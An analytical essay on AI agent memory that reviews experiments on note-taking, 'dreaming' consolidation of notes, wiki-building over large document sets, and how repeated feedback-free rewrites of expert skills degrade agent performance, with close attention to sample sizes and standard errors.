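On this task, Opus 5 with notes did much better than the newer Opus 5.5 without them. Notes also narrowed the gap between the three models from as much as 0.09 to about 0.02. Perhaps the notes make up for what the weaker model can't work out by itself, or perhaps 0.84 is close to the highest score the task allows. These averages include the first few questions, when the models have few notes, so they probably understate how much the notes help later.

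The task suits note-taking unusually well because all the questions concern the same kind of work and the agent finds out the right answer every time. An agent that writes market reports almost never learns what the right report would have been, so it has much less evidence for deciding which of its guesses to keep as rules.

### Too many instructions, or too few

Anthropic also tested specific rules for what the models should write down, one at a time. When it told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, both lost most of the gain from memory.

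A failure shows an agent something it didn't know, but a correct answer can too. The agent might guess that "active customer" means anyone with an order in the past year and find out from the grader that it was right. Under the rule, it wouldn't write this down and would have to guess again in the next session. I suspect that most of the lost gain came from cases like this, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

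Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, needed more direction. It read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled.

Anthropic now gives its best models only light guidance, telling them to write a note when somebody asks or when something is clearly worth remembering. Detailed memory rules written for an older model may therefore hold back a newer one. A team could check by running the same tasks without the rules.

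### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic also had its models play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which the player earns badges by beating gym leaders. Each model started with a folder it could read from and write to. Anthropic compared the folders of two models after about 10,000 steps.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. It ended up with 413 files in 225 folders and had won one badge. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called global.md, and had won four badges. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Аналіз минулого досвіду* (2026), puts Sonnet 3.7's notes at about 978,000 characters and Fable 5's at about 43,400.

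Most of what Sonnet 3.7 recorded soon went out of date, because the state of the game kept changing. The model spent more and more of its time going through its files instead of playing. Around step 10,000, it began building its fourth set of "master" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and didn't move in the game.

Fable 5 used global.md for its current goal, plans for upcoming gym battles and rules for its own note-taking. One of its two folders held directions for each route, and the other held what it had learned about how the game works. It didn't record anything the screen showed, such as how much money the player had.

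Even these notes weren't all reliable. Fable 5 failed to catch a Magikarp with seven balls in a row, then changed the rhythm of its button presses and caught it with the next ball. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three or more failures. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, and Magikarp is one of the easiest to catch, so the next ball might have worked anyway.

The two models differ in much more than their notes, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer notes lead to more badges. Fable 5 is far newer and would probably have played better with any folder of notes. *on getting unstuck*, an essay about Claude's long struggle with the game, credits some of the progress to better tools and a lot of it to the model "getting smarter". Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game, but it too is much stronger than Sonnet 3.7.

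Swapping the two models' folders would distinguish between the two explanations. If Fable 5 slowed down badly when it started from Sonnet 3.7's 413 files, the notes would be part of the reason Sonnet 3.7 played worse. If Fable 5 tidied the files and kept progressing, good notes would look more like a result of playing better than a cause of it.

### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

Anthropic's clearest case for dreaming came from the same game. To get from Pewter City to Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and exit in the east. A player who goes over a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they came by and can't climb up again.

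Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their Pokémon, as a landmark. The building is on the west side of Mt. Moon, but Claude noted that it was on the east side. So when Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as finished in its notes. A few steps later it went over the ledge.

This could have alerted Claude to the mistake. But its navigation tool didn't show the ledge, and Claude used the false note to explain away the evidence that the note was wrong. It decided that it had been on the correct side of the mountain and had walked too far west.

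Anthropic then ran a dream on this folder. The model compared the notes with the transcripts of earlier play, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, Claude walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City. With the old folder, it fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop instead of going in circles, and received an automatic reply to continue. It went back to Pewter City for healing and supplies, and still hadn't reached Cerulean when the run ended.

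I think the case convincingly shows that a dream can find and fix a false note, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic compared just one run with the corrected notes to one without them, and Claude has had trouble at Mt. Moon for other reasons. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an early version took 78 hours to get out of the cave on one run, even though a second copy of Claude was helping to maintain its knowledge base. The run with the false note might have failed anyway, though the note does seem to have caused the repeated falls.

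The researchers also chose a folder that they knew contained an important error. The owner of a real memory store doesn't know which notes are false, and a dream might also spoil true ones. To estimate both risks, a tester could plant 20 false notes in a store with 200 true ones and run a dream. If the dream fixed 15 of the false notes and spoiled two of the true ones, most owners would be pleased, but if it spoiled 30 of the true ones, they'd be better off without it.

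### What transcripts can correct

A note records a conclusion and usually leaves out the observations behind it. One of Claude's notes placed the Pokémon Center east of the mountain, and another listed Mt. Moon as finished. The two notes were consistent, so a model that read only the notes could have merged them into a single entry that was still wrong.

The transcript also records the order of events. If Claude walked east from Pewter City and reached the Pokémon Center without going through the cave, it must be on the near side of the cave. The model could work this out by putting the observations in order, even if no single observation showed it. That is easier when reading the whole record than when playing the game and deciding where to go next.

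Correcting an agent's memory matters because an uncorrected memory can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. After the change, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

However, a transcript also contains the agent's own false statements. For example, Claude said during play that the mountain was behind it, and the transcript includes that remark along with the game's output. A dreaming model has to trust the output over the agent's remarks. This is fairly easy in a video game, because the output shows the game's actual state. The model in Zou's experiment had no such output to check the altered messages against.

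Transcripts are also little help in checking the Magikarp rule. They would show that seven balls failed and that the next one worked after Claude changed its timing, but not whether the timing caused the catch. To find that out, the agent would need to throw more balls, some with the new rhythm and some with the old, unless past sessions already contained enough attempts of both kinds. So I expect dreaming to be good at correcting notes about where things are and what was said, and much worse at correcting explanations of why something worked.

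These errors matter most in the short text at the top of the memory, because the software loads it at the start of every session. A dream can move a note there so that the agent doesn't have to search for it or even know that it exists, but a wrong note is then loaded every time too. Anthropic wants this text to stay small, partly because models follow long instruction files less closely, so it has the dream move details into lower-level files and leave links to them.

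### A wiki for 350,000 files

The largest experiment tested whether dreaming could organize more material than an agent could read at once. Anthropic used the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it bought in May. The collection has about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Anthropic wrote 25 questions about it, with criteria for grading the answers.

Agents running on Opus 5 then built a wiki, a set of linked pages that each gather what the model knows about one subject. They explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original documents. Each session continued from where the last had stopped, and a shared log kept the agents coordinated. Anthropic measured how many of the grading criteria the answers met as the number of sessions grew from 2 to 128:

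| What the agent could use | Start | After 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Search and wiki | 54% | 61% |
| Search only | 53% | 53% |

The rise from 13% to 48% is the most striking result, and it's far too large to be luck. But more sessions were bound to help, because the wiki contained little after the first two, and an agent that can use only the wiki can't answer questions about anything missing from it. Even after all 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than ordinary search.

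A company that already has search would care more about the difference between 53% and 61%. On 25 questions, eight points equal about two full answers. If each question were marked right or wrong and the two sets of results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 14 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because the agents answered the same questions each time and could earn partial credit. Even so, a different set of 25 questions could easily have produced no difference.

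Agents with both tools also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. Whether this saves tokens overall depends on how many it took to build the wiki. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, a made-up figure, the wiki took 64 million tokens to build, and agents would have to answer 3,200 questions to save that many. A large company might ask that many in a month. A team with a few dozen questions would use more tokens overall in return for better answers, and it should first check whether the agent could answer equally well by using some of those tokens for a longer search.

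The wiki also tests a rather different activity from the Mt. Moon experiment, though Anthropic calls both dreaming. The agents at Stainless read a company's files, whereas the model at Mt. Moon reviewed records of its own play. Building the wiki is closer to sleep-time compute, which prepares background material in advance. A good result for the wiki is therefore weak evidence that agents learn from their own past work.

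### Where a map helps a lawyer

Anthropic also tested wikis on legal work, using Harvey's LAB benchmark and a set of merger documents. One test had 24 questions about mergers. More than half required information from several documents, and many needed arithmetic or judgment. Agents that consulted the wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents that could only search.

I think this is the best result for the wiki, because a lawyer would expect it. Suppose a question asks how much the buyer would owe if every supplier ended its contract when the company changed hands. An agent with search has to find every contract and recognize the relevant clause in each, however it is worded. If the wiki has a page on what happens after a change of ownership, most of that work is already done. But the sample is again small. By the same rough calculation as before, the 14-point difference has a standard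 error of about 11 points.

The wiki gave no clear advantage in another LAB task, where the agent could usually find each point it needed in a single document. Search already led the agent to the right page, so it didn't need the wiki's map of how the documents were related.

In a third experiment, the agents turned ten documents totaling 115 KB into a 68-page wiki of 203 KB, 1.77 times the size of its source. 机器之心 compares the result to Borges's story about mapmakers who draw a map as large as the empire. The agents had copied out the details at length without abstracting anything from them. A wiki makes sense for 420 million tokens, but 115 KB of English text is only about 30,000 tokens. A current model can read that in one go, so the agent may as well use the documents directly.

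### The table that several agents overwrote

The most instructive failure came from a simulated purchase of a company. The agent had to write a brief from a set of contracts, and graders scored it on whether it described the contracts' terms correctly.

The first instructions for building the wiki were basic and didn't explain what the wiki was for. Several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote each other's work. The finished table summarized the terms badly and left some out. A brief based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for, or 72%.

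Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failure, propose changes to the instructions and rebuild the wiki. Claude worked out for itself that the contract terms mattered most. Under the new instructions, each contract got its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word instead of summarizing them in a shared table. The next brief covered more of the facts.

Giving every page a single author stops agents from overwriting each other's work. Quoting the terms prevents a summary from dropping an exception, such as a clause that applies only if the buyer is a competitor. Anthropic's existing check for conflicting edits would help with overwriting, but a table full of poor summaries could still pass it.

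The repair depended on the graders' list. Without it, nobody would have known that 16 facts were missing, and the brief might have looked good. Most teams that run a dream don't have such a list, so they would notice the gap only when a lawyer asked about a term that wasn't in the brief.

The improved score probably also overstates how well the new instructions work, because Claude wrote them after failing on this same task. As with SkillOpt's validation tasks, some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Anthropic could test this by building two wikis for a different set of contracts, one with the old instructions and one with the new. I expect the new instructions to do better, since single authors and exact quotations should help with almost any contract, but I don't know by how much.

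### Searching the transcripts instead

Anthropic sells the service it tested, wrote some of the questions and decided which experiments to publish. It did publish several failures, which makes the positive results easier to believe. An outside comparison would be stronger evidence, and the only existing one conflicts with Anthropic's positive results.

*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) argues that an agent can do without most of this machinery. Kumar works at Hatchery, another company with a product to promote. Researchers there let an agent run database queries and searches over the complete log of its own past. They found that this matched or beat specialized memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks and worked better with more capable models. With strong models, dreaming did not improve on the logs.

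Kumar's explanation is that every memory system compresses the past before anyone knows what will be needed later, and loses something useful. An agent that searches the full log can wait until it has a question and then look for what it needs. This fits Anthropic's own result on the Stainless documents, where search alone beat the wiki alone. It fits the merger questions less well, because the wiki beat search there by 14 points.

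The main weakness of the argument is that an agent has to doubt something before it searches. At Mt. Moon, the evidence against the note was already in the transcripts, and an agent with a search tool could have found it. But Claude thought it knew where the Pokémon Center was, so it had no reason to look. A dream can check a note that nobody has questioned, and I think this is a better reason to run one than keeping notes tidy or saving tokens.

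An agent can also check its notes without rewriting all of them. Kumar proposes keeping an event log that nobody can alter, with summaries and other views built on top of it, so that the agent can always go back to the record. A dream could then correct only the notes that conflict with the log. At Mt. Moon, that would have meant changing the position of one building.

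## What thirty rewrites without feedback did to expert skills

In the dream at Mt. Moon, the model could correct a false note because it had transcripts to check the note against. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, a study from November 2026, Guo and colleagues tested revision without that kind of evidence. Six models each rewrote experts' skills thirty times. They had only the text, its topic and an instruction to find problems and improve it, with no task to try, no results to look at and no judge. All six then did worse with the skills they had rewritten than with the originals.

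### What an expert's skill is worth

The study's main benchmark is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task comes with real data, skills that draw on human expertise, and a program that checks the result. Li and colleagues rejected submissions whose skills gave away the answer.

With the skills, 18 combinations of model and agent software passed 50.5% of the tasks on average, compared with 33.9% without them. In one task, the agent must find the stations at risk of flooding from streamflow records. Agents without the skill tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. Agents with the skill, which gives the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this and the function calls for fitting it, passed 68.5% of the time. Skills added 28.8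 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which models already know well.

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills for each task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills, and pass rates fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below the rates with no skill at all. In twelve attempts the researchers read, agents often hadn't opened the skills. An unopened skill can't do much harm, so this doesn't explain the whole drop. In one case, the agent used a skill that said a 3D scan was in millimeters, and it reported a mass about a thousand times off. The expert's skill for that task warned against this assumption, though the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept millimeters too. The experiment shows that agents did worse with their own skills than with the experts', but it can't separate the effect of bad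 content from the effect of agents not reading the skills.

### Losses from the first rewrite

Guo and colleagues started from the experts' skills instead. They used one skill per SkillsBench task and had the models rewrite only its main document, not its scripts. Each new version replaced the last. The average pass rate started at 40.2% and was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after thirty. Nearly half the drop came from the first rewrite, which matters because few people would ask a model to improve the same file thirty times.

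Two other benchmarks put the whole skill in the prompt, so the agent didn't have to open it. On LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations from patients' notes, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%. The models scored 81.1% there without any skill, so after thirty rewrites the skill was worse than none. There was no comparison with a no-skill score on SkillsBench.

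A single pass through 87 tasks is noisy. GPT-5.6-Luna lost 23.0 points in the main comparison, the most of any model. When Guo and colleagues ran it sixteen times with each version of the skills, the rewritten skills did worse every time, but the average loss was smaller, at 13.2 points. Using that figure would lower the six models' average loss from 14.6 points to about 13.

More attempts didn't make up for the loss. With sixteen tries at each task, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 75% of the tasks at least once with the original skills and 63% with the rewritten ones. It solved fourteen tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the rewritten ones, while the reverse was true of only two.

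### Ten samples of the model's prior

Guo and colleagues sampled each model's prior by having it write ten skills from a one-sentence topic and a target length, without showing it the expert's document.

They then measured how close a skill s was to these ten self-written skills:

D(s) = (average distance from s to the ten) ÷ (average distance between two of the ten)

The distance, D, depends on the words that two texts share, and distinctive words such as command names count for more. A skill with D = 1 is as close to the ten model-written versions as they are to each other. The experts' skills averaged 1.37. The rewritten skills were at 1.19 after five rounds and 1.22 after thirty, a little under halfway from the experts' skills to the model-written versions.

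Pass rates kept falling after the distance leveled off, so overall wording couldn't explain the whole decline. Guo and colleagues split each expert skill into items, such as a list entry, a paragraph or a block of code. A model judged which of the ten self-written skills contained the same point, and whether each rewritten skill still contained it in full. The researchers counted an item as outside the prior if none of the ten contained it. After thirty rounds, the rewritten skills kept 23.1% of these items on average, compared with 84.2% of the items that all ten contained.

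Suppose a company has an invoicing skill with 20 items. Twelve are things any model would write, such as checking the total and keeping a copy. The other eight are things only the company's bookkeeper knows, such as that Alder's portal rejects filenames with spaces. At the average rates, thirty rewrites would leave

12 × 0.842 ≈ 10 general items, and
8 × 0.231 ≈ 2 of the bookkeeper's items.

The new skill would still read like a sensible guide to invoicing. But the agent didn't need to be told to check the total, and the skill would be missing six of the eight items that the agent couldn't have supplied itself.

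On SkillsBench, models dropped about half of the items outside the prior in the first rewrite alone, and 23% of the others. Of the items lost in that rewrite, 6% of those outside the prior were present again after the thirtieth, compared with 30% of the others.

The judge counted an item as lost if the model had weakened or changed it, even if the change was an improvement. The judge was also one of the six models in the study, GPT-5.6-Luna. Guo and colleagues checked its work on 20 tasks with two other judges. The gap in losses between the two kinds of item was 49.5 points using GPT-5.6-Luna's labels, and 52.5 and 40.7 points using the other judges' labels. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Luna an unchanged copy of the original without telling it, it found no losses. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the judge.

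Having a different model do the rewriting probably wouldn't help much, because models tend to lack the same knowledge. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with 48% expected by chance. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol used each other's rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the originals. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found a similar limit when models revised answers to questions. A single revision added almost no information or lost some, and further rounds brought no lasting gains, even when the second model made different mistakes from the first.

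### Putting the lost items back

Rewriting also adds text, and bad additions might have caused the decline. To test this, Guo and colleagues took the skills from round thirty, removed any weakened versions of lost items, and put back the experts' wording. They did this separately for items outside the prior and for the other lost items, which at least one self-written skill had contained. The table shows average scores in percent:

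| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| With the other lost items restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| With items outside the prior restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| With all lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the lost points, twice as many as restoring the other items. This is good evidence that losing them caused much of the decline. Even with everything restored, the skills scored more than 4 points below the originals, so the models' additions or the changed order of the text may also have done some harm.

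The two groups of restored items differed in length, so Guo and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They made two versions of each original skill, deleting the same amount of text from both, up to a quarter of the skill. Deleting only items outside the prior lowered pass rates by 4.6 points, while deleting only other items raised them by 0.6. These figures are rough because they come from two models and one run of each version, but they agree with the restoration test.

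The largest losses came on τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers under an airline's or a shop's written policy. After thirty rewrites of the policies, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. A model can't work out an airline's rules from general knowledge, because the airline could have chosen different ones. GPT-6.1-Sol's rewritten policies kept 66% of the items a model couldn't work out this way, so an agent can fail most tasks even when most of those items survive.

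### SkillDiff marks the text instead

Since the original skill already contains the valuable items, Guo and colleagues tried drawing the agent's attention to them without rewriting anything. Their method, SkillDiff, has the model write ten skills from the topic, as before, and finds the expert's items that are missing from all ten. It marks each one with a bold tag and adds an instruction at the top for the agent to carry the tagged steps into its plan as written, without substituting a generic approach. Deleting the tags and the instruction restores the original file exactly.

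The tags raised the SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points on average. All six models improved, by anything from 1.1 points, which is a single task, to 12.6. GPT-5.6-Luna's score varies by about 4 points from run to run, and if the other models vary as much, the average gain has a standard error of

√(4² + 4²) ÷ √6 ≈ 2.3 points.

The gain is about twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Guo and colleagues compared the tagged skills only with the untagged ones, so some of the gain may come from the note itself, since any reminder to follow the skill closely might help. Tagging the same number of random items would show how much the choice of items matters.

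SkillDiff needs 21 model calls per skill and adds about 129 words to what the agent reads. It can't detect whether an item is still true, so it suits skills that somebody keeps up to date. If Alder gave up its portal last month, the instruction to use the portal would still be just as far outside the prior, so SkillDiff would tag it and the agent would follow it more faithfully.

### When one rewrite erases almost everything

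About a year earlier, *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had described a more sudden loss in an agent that kept a growing file of strategies for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. The model rewrote the whole file at each step. By step 60, the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model replaced it with a 122-token file, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any file. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

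A check on file size would have caught that rewrite, but it would probably miss the losses in Guo and colleagues' study, where the models had a target length and could fill the space with their own advice.

Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, avoids this problem by never letting a model write out the whole file. The file is a list of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it proved helpful or harmful. After a task, one model call draws lessons from it and another turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds them to the list, so the model can't drop an old entry just by failing to repeat it. A separate step removes near-duplicates.

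On the standard AppWorld tasks, the agent averaged 53.3 with no file, 56.9 with a version of ACE that rewrote the whole file, and 70.3 with the version that made small edits. In this test of one model on one benchmark, rewriting the whole file removed most of ACE's benefit.

Small edits don't ensure that new entries are correct. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the right answers on a task of labeling terms in financial documents, accuracy in one setup fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, below the score with no file. Small edits also tend to produce long files. Zhang and colleagues prefer long files because they think models can pick out what matters. However, Li and colleagues found that the longest skills added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for shorter ones. Only five tasks had skills that long, so this isn't strong evidence against long files.

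A long file may also lose more if a model later rewrites it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 preserved documents over repeated editing. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7% after two interactions and 3.6% after twenty. This gives owners who let a file grow through small edits more reason to avoid an occasional full rewrite.

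### Which working systems resemble the experiment

An obvious objection to Guo and colleagues' study is that agents in use have transcripts, comments or tests, and the study removed all of them on purpose. How far its results apply depends on what a system shows the model, how much text the model can replace, and whether anything checks the new version:

| Process | Evidence besides the files | Text it can replace | Check before use |
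|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment | None | The whole document | None |
| Hermes's merging pass | Usage records | Whole skills | None by default |
| Hermes's background review | The recent conversation | Usually one passage | None by default |
| Anthropic's dreaming | 1 to 100 transcripts | The whole store, in a copy | None unless the owner adds one |
| Warp's loop | Reviewers' comments | A small edit | A person reads it |
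| SkillOpt | Scored transcripts | Up to four passages per step | A higher validation score |

The closest match, which isn't in the table, is a person who asks a model to tidy, shorten or adapt a skill and saves the result without trying it. This is easy to do with any chatbot, and the person may well prefer the new version because it reads better.

Hermes's optional merging pass is the next closest to the experiment. The agent itself wrote most of the skills that Nous Research lets this pass rewrite, so they contain no expert's text. But a skill written after an hour of failed attempts can still contain facts that a model couldn't supply from its training, such as an odd setting on one server. A model that merges that skill with two others works from the finished text alone, without the failures that made the setting worth recording. Hermes's everyday edits resemble the experiment less,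 since each follows a real conversation.

Dreaming is harder to classify. Anthropic lets the model read up to 100 past sessions, but a store may contain notes from hundreds. If a note from March has no matching transcript in the batch, the dreaming model has little to work from except the note and its own prior, much like the models in Guo and colleagues' study. An owner could reduce this risk by including the older sessions where the agent learned something important.

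Warp's loop and SkillOpt resemble the experiment least, and SkillOpt's gate would probably have rejected many of the rewrites that lowered scores by 7 points. But as Guo and colleagues point out, a rewrite can pass the tasks in a test and still lose knowledge needed elsewhere. If none of the validation tasks involves Alder's portal, an edit that deletes the line about filenames scores the same as one that keeps it.

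Even with feedback, most rewrites aren't good. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) gave models transcripts of successes, failures or both, and tested every revision on validation tasks. Only 55 of 388 candidates, about one in seven, set a new best score. At that rate, a system that keeps every revision would be relying heavily on luck, even with transcripts. The 11 skills that the procedure finally selected all came from runs in which the model had seen failures. Failures may help because they can show the model something that is in neither the skill nor the model's prior knowledge.

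The experiment may also overstate the harm to ordinary skills. Li and colleagues chose good skills for their benchmark, with an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Good skills have few flaws to fix and a lot of useful detail that a rewrite can remove. A skill full of errors or outdated advice could improve. The instruction to identify problems also encourages changes, and a model told to keep every specific command might do less damage.

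Guo and colleagues suggest that future rewriting methods leave the items outside the prior alone and change only the rest. An owner could build a simple version now by using the ten self-written skills to find those items, then having a script check after each rewrite that they remain word for word. The script would need an exception for items that new evidence contradicts. Otherwise, the agent would keep uploading invoices to a portal that Alder no longer uses.

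## Whether gains last over long runs of revision

Guo and colleagues gave their models no evidence, and the skills got worse from the first rewrite. A system that learns from scored attempts or comments is more likely to improve a skill at first, but it may still lose that gain over the next thirty edits.

### What a final score leaves out

Suppose an agent resolves 50% of support tickets in January. A model revises its skills thirty times over the spring, and in June the agent resolves 62%. These two scores are not enough to tell how much the revisions helped. The vendor may have fixed the ticket search in April, in which case the January skills would also resolve 62% in June. Or version 8 of the skills may have reached 70%, and the 22 revisions since then lowered the rate by 8 points. Or the agent may have improved only on ten questions that customers keep repeating, and would do no better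 on tickets about a new product.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, used three methods to revise agents over five passes through 80 tasks, saving copies of the agents along the way. Some copies from the middle of a run were useful, but the performance of later ones collapsed, and frequent updates didn't always raise scores on held-out tasks. Only one method, AHE, which can change an agent's tools and runtime software as well as its text, improved scores on all three held-out sets. ACE, which keeps a growing list of strategies, made only modest gains.

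### Five methods in a simulated market

*Beyond Endpoint Performance*, from September 2026, tracked five methods of revising skills across successive versions of the skills, while the model stayed the same. Its agents trade a single asset. In a typical episode, an agent starts with 10,000 in cash and 20 units of the asset, and can place orders at three points over 24 steps. The agent sees past prices, estimates of the asset's underlying value and its own trading limits. Its score is its return, minus penalties for breaking the limits or letting losses grow too large.

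The agent trades in one of six kinds of market and doesn't know which. In one kind, a price that moves away from the underlying value tends to return to it, so selling an overpriced asset is profitable. In another, prices keep moving in the same direction, so the same sale would come too early. A good skill helps the agent work out from the prices which kind of market it is in.

Each method had five learning episodes and could revise its skill after each one. The researchers froze a copy of the skill before the first episode and after each of the five, then tested all six copies on episodes that had not been used for revision. Some were similar to the learning episodes but had new price paths. Others also changed the format of the information or the other traders in the market.

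The researchers compared average scores in two ways:

gain = score with the skill − score of an agent that never revises anything

effect of the skill = score with the skill − score of the same version with the skill removed

If a method shows a gain but removing the skill changes nothing, the skill didn't produce the gain.

SkillOpt keeps small edits that raise a validation score. SkillBoost writes several candidate documents and keeps the best one that raises the average without making too many individual cases worse. SkillX, Trace2Skill and SkillGrad save their changes without testing performance. The table gives their results in points of the trading score:

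| Method | Gain, similar episodes | Gain, changed episodes | Effect of the skill | Extra forgetting | Extra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 36 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 | −0.21 | 87 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.66 | 17 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 | −0.48 | 30 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 | −0.22 | 28 |

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested an agent on one kind of market, let it learn from three other kinds, and tested it again. The table shows how much more its performance fell, on average, than that of the agent that never revises, so a negative number is good.

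All five methods gained on similar episodes, but only SkillBoost and Trace2Skill also gained on changed ones. SkillOpt's results show why it helps to test an agent with its skill removed. If the two kinds of episode count equally, SkillOpt's agent beat the agent that never revises by about 0.25 on average. Removing its skill made almost no difference, so it must have still been ahead by about 0.28 without the skill. Neither agent had a skill to read in that comparison, so the difference is probably chance, and other differences of that size in the table may be too.

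SkillBoost's gains are harder to dismiss because they depend on the skill being present. However, the same seven researchers developed both SkillBoost and the benchmark. The conditions also suited SkillOpt poorly, as it normally learns from 40 tasks at each step but had only one here.

The forgetting test also needed a control, which was the agent that never revises. It did worse on 23.6% of its retests, although it had learned nothing it could forget. SkillOpt's agent did worse slightly less often, on 20.8%, but its average loss in those cases was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the control. An owner who tracks only how often scores drop could miss a few large losses.

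### The same lessons in a different order

In a smaller test, the researchers gave the agents the same five learning episodes in three different orders. SkillOpt gained 5.6 points with the original order, lost 3.9 with the reverse order and gained 0.9 with a third. SkillBoost lost 0.2 points with the original order, gained 5.9 with the reverse order and gained 0.6 with the third. A test that used only one order could therefore have favored either method, depending on the order chosen.

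The order of episodes matters because each edit builds on earlier ones. If selling early pays off in the first episode, the model may record it as the main rule and treat later failures as exceptions. If the failures came first, the model could instead write a rule against selling early and treat the success as an exception.

Results also depend on when a method is tested. In some runs, the researchers reversed a market rule after the third episode. After one episode under the new rule, SkillBoost went from 0.28 points below the control to 0.38 above it, then fell back to the control's level after the next. SkillOpt went from 0.03 above the control to 0.56 below it, then rose to 0.44 above it, so the ranking of the two methods reversed between one update and the next. None of the methods' improvements under the new rule was statistically significant, so it remains doubtful that any of the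 five can reliably replace an outdated rule.

Choosing between edits seems to be harder than writing them. In another experiment, the researchers had a model write four candidate edits at each update instead of one. The best available candidate was better, but the agent's score on changed episodes fell by 1.5 points. Validation results agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. A stricter gate cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly by accepting fewer edits, but the system then missed a better candidate in 16.5% of cases.

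Five updates are also not many. A skill that an agent revises every night would reach its fifth update within a week.

### A lead that came before the skills

Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, tested an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard to operate four desktop programs: the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, the word processor Writer and the email program Thunderbird. The agent ran for 20 to 40 rounds, attempting the same 15 to 26 tasks in a program each round. After each round, a model read the records and the grader's scores, then created, edited or deleted skills for the next round. A control agent used the same models and tasks, but its skill library was always empty.

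For the first five rounds, the main agent's library was empty as well, because the system doesn't create a skill until it has observed a task five times. Skills therefore can't explain any difference between the two agents during this warm-up. The table shows how far the main agent was ahead of the control, in percentage points:

| Program | Lead during warm-up | Lead afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
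| GIMP | −4.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| VLC | 4.7 | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| Writer | 9.1 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| Thunderbird | −6.7 | 12.4 | 19.1 |

Hu and colleagues' agent led by 11.8 points in Writer, but the skills may have added only 2.7, because the warm-up figures show it was already 9.1 points ahead before it had any skills. In GIMP and Thunderbird, the agent started behind, so its later lead may understate how much the skills helped.

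Whether to subtract the early lead depends on where it came from. If something gave one run a lasting advantage, such as a more responsive computer, subtracting is right. If the agent was merely lucky in the first five rounds, that luck wouldn't carry over, and 11.8 would be the better estimate. Luck is possible here. Writer has 23 tasks, so each agent made 115 attempts during the warm-up. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, the difference between the agents would have a standard error of

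√(2 × 0.25 / 115) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 points. Hu and colleagues ran each agent only once per program, so they can't separate the two explanations. A second run of the control would have shown how far two agents without skills can drift apart.

The library probably helped overall. Averaged over the four programs, the lead was less than 1 point during the warm-up and about 12 points afterwards. But the tasks never changed, so the agent may have got better at those tasks without getting better at new ones. In GIMP, 43% of the skills it loaded came from a different task than the one it was doing. This suggests the agent found some skills relevant to other tasks, though it doesn't show whether they helped.

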